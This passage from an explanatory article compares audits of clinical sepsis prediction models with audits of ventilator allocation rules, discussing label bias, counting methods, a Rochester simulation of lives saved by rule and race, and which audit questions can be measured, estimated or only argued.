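SOFA-2, an updated score released in 2025, raised the AUC for death from 0.77 to 0.79, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. A hospital that adopts it for rationing should repeat the comparison at equal scores, because a small rise in AUC does not show whether the racial error is gone.

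### Where clinical audits are weaker than they look

The sepsis study's reference standard depends on what doctors did, because a patient counts as a case only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient's sepsis, the audit counts the patient as healthy and the prediction as correct. This can cause label bias. If doctors tend to overlook a group's symptoms, fewer of its cases will be recorded, and the model will appear to work well for that group.

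The warnings can also change the outcome they are meant to predict. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis and makes the alert look right. Early treatment may instead prevent the organ damage, which makes a correct alert look false. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which is reassuring, but the two effects could have cancelled out.

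The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the developer advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if there is no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The model gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining Michigan cases, but for only about 42% of all Michigan cases if the excluded ones are counted as missed.

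A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its predictions are counted. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, but 0.76 when they judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier tests of the model's first version had produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings saved lives.

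### What a written rule and a complete list make possible

Allocation is easier to audit than clinical decisions in some ways. Anyone can recalculate a Massachusetts priority score from the published points, whereas Epic's model is proprietary and a doctor's judgement at the bedside may leave no record. Transplant registries include the people who were turned down as well as those who got an organ. An auditor who has the rule and the whole list can apply a different rule and see whose place changes.

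Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, using 3,707 admissions of patients who needed ventilators at hospitals in Rochester, New York. They simulated a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients and counted how many more people each rule would save than a lottery. Like the Boston team, they assumed that patients without a ventilator would die.

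| Rule | Lives saved per 1,000 patients | Per 1,000 Black patients | Per 1,000 Hispanic patients | Per 1,000 White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado: SOFA, other illnesses and age | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York: SOFA in three bands | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
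| Maryland: SOFA bands and other illnesses | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

In this simulation, putting the youngest first saved both the most lives and the most years of life, though ethicists had often assumed that planners must choose between the two. New York's rule lost lives partly because its bands were so wide that about 86% of patients fell into the top one, where a lottery decided between them. The simulation ranked patients in random pairs, and ranking them all together would probably have shown larger gaps between the rules.

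In Rochester, most of the rules favoured Black and Hispanic patients, the opposite of the result in Boston. These patients were younger than White patients and had slightly lower SOFA scores. A finding about race from one city's hospitals may therefore be wrong for another's, as with the sepsis model's cut-offs.

Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality "levelling down", because it would deny Black and Hispanic patients large gains for little benefit to White patients. But the benefit to White patients isn't that small. Among 1,000 patients with Rochester's mix, moving from New York's rule to youngest first would save about 19 more Black and Hispanic patients but about 7 fewer White patients. The simulation shows this tradeoff, which no audit of individual bedside decisions could do, but people still have to decide whether to accept it.

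### What can be measured, estimated or only argued

In this table, "measured" means an auditor with good records can answer the question directly. "Estimated" means the answer depends on assumptions, which the auditor should state. "Argued" means data can inform the answer but can't settle it.

| Audit question | Clinical decision algorithm | Allocation algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software follow its written rule? | Measured, if the vendor allows it | Measured, if the rule and inputs are available |
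| Does the score predict its target? | Measured, though treatment can distort the result | Measured before launch; estimated once the service changes outcomes |
| Do people with equal scores have equal outcomes in every group? | Measured, if the records are equally good for each group | Measured for recorded outcomes; estimated for need |
| How many people who needed help did it miss? | Estimated, because doctors don't test everyone | Estimated, because some people never enter the pool |
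| Did acting on the score improve patients' health? | Estimated, best from a trial | Estimated, best from a trial or lottery |
| Who would get help under a different rule? | Measured: each patient's result stands alone | Measured, by running the whole list again |
| How many people would live or die under that rule? | Estimated | Estimated, including the harm to those who lose their place |
| What counts as a correct decision? | Argued, but usually with wide agreement | Argued, often with deep disagreement |
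| How much total benefit should be given up for a more equal distribution? | Seldom arises unless staff or equipment run short | Argued |
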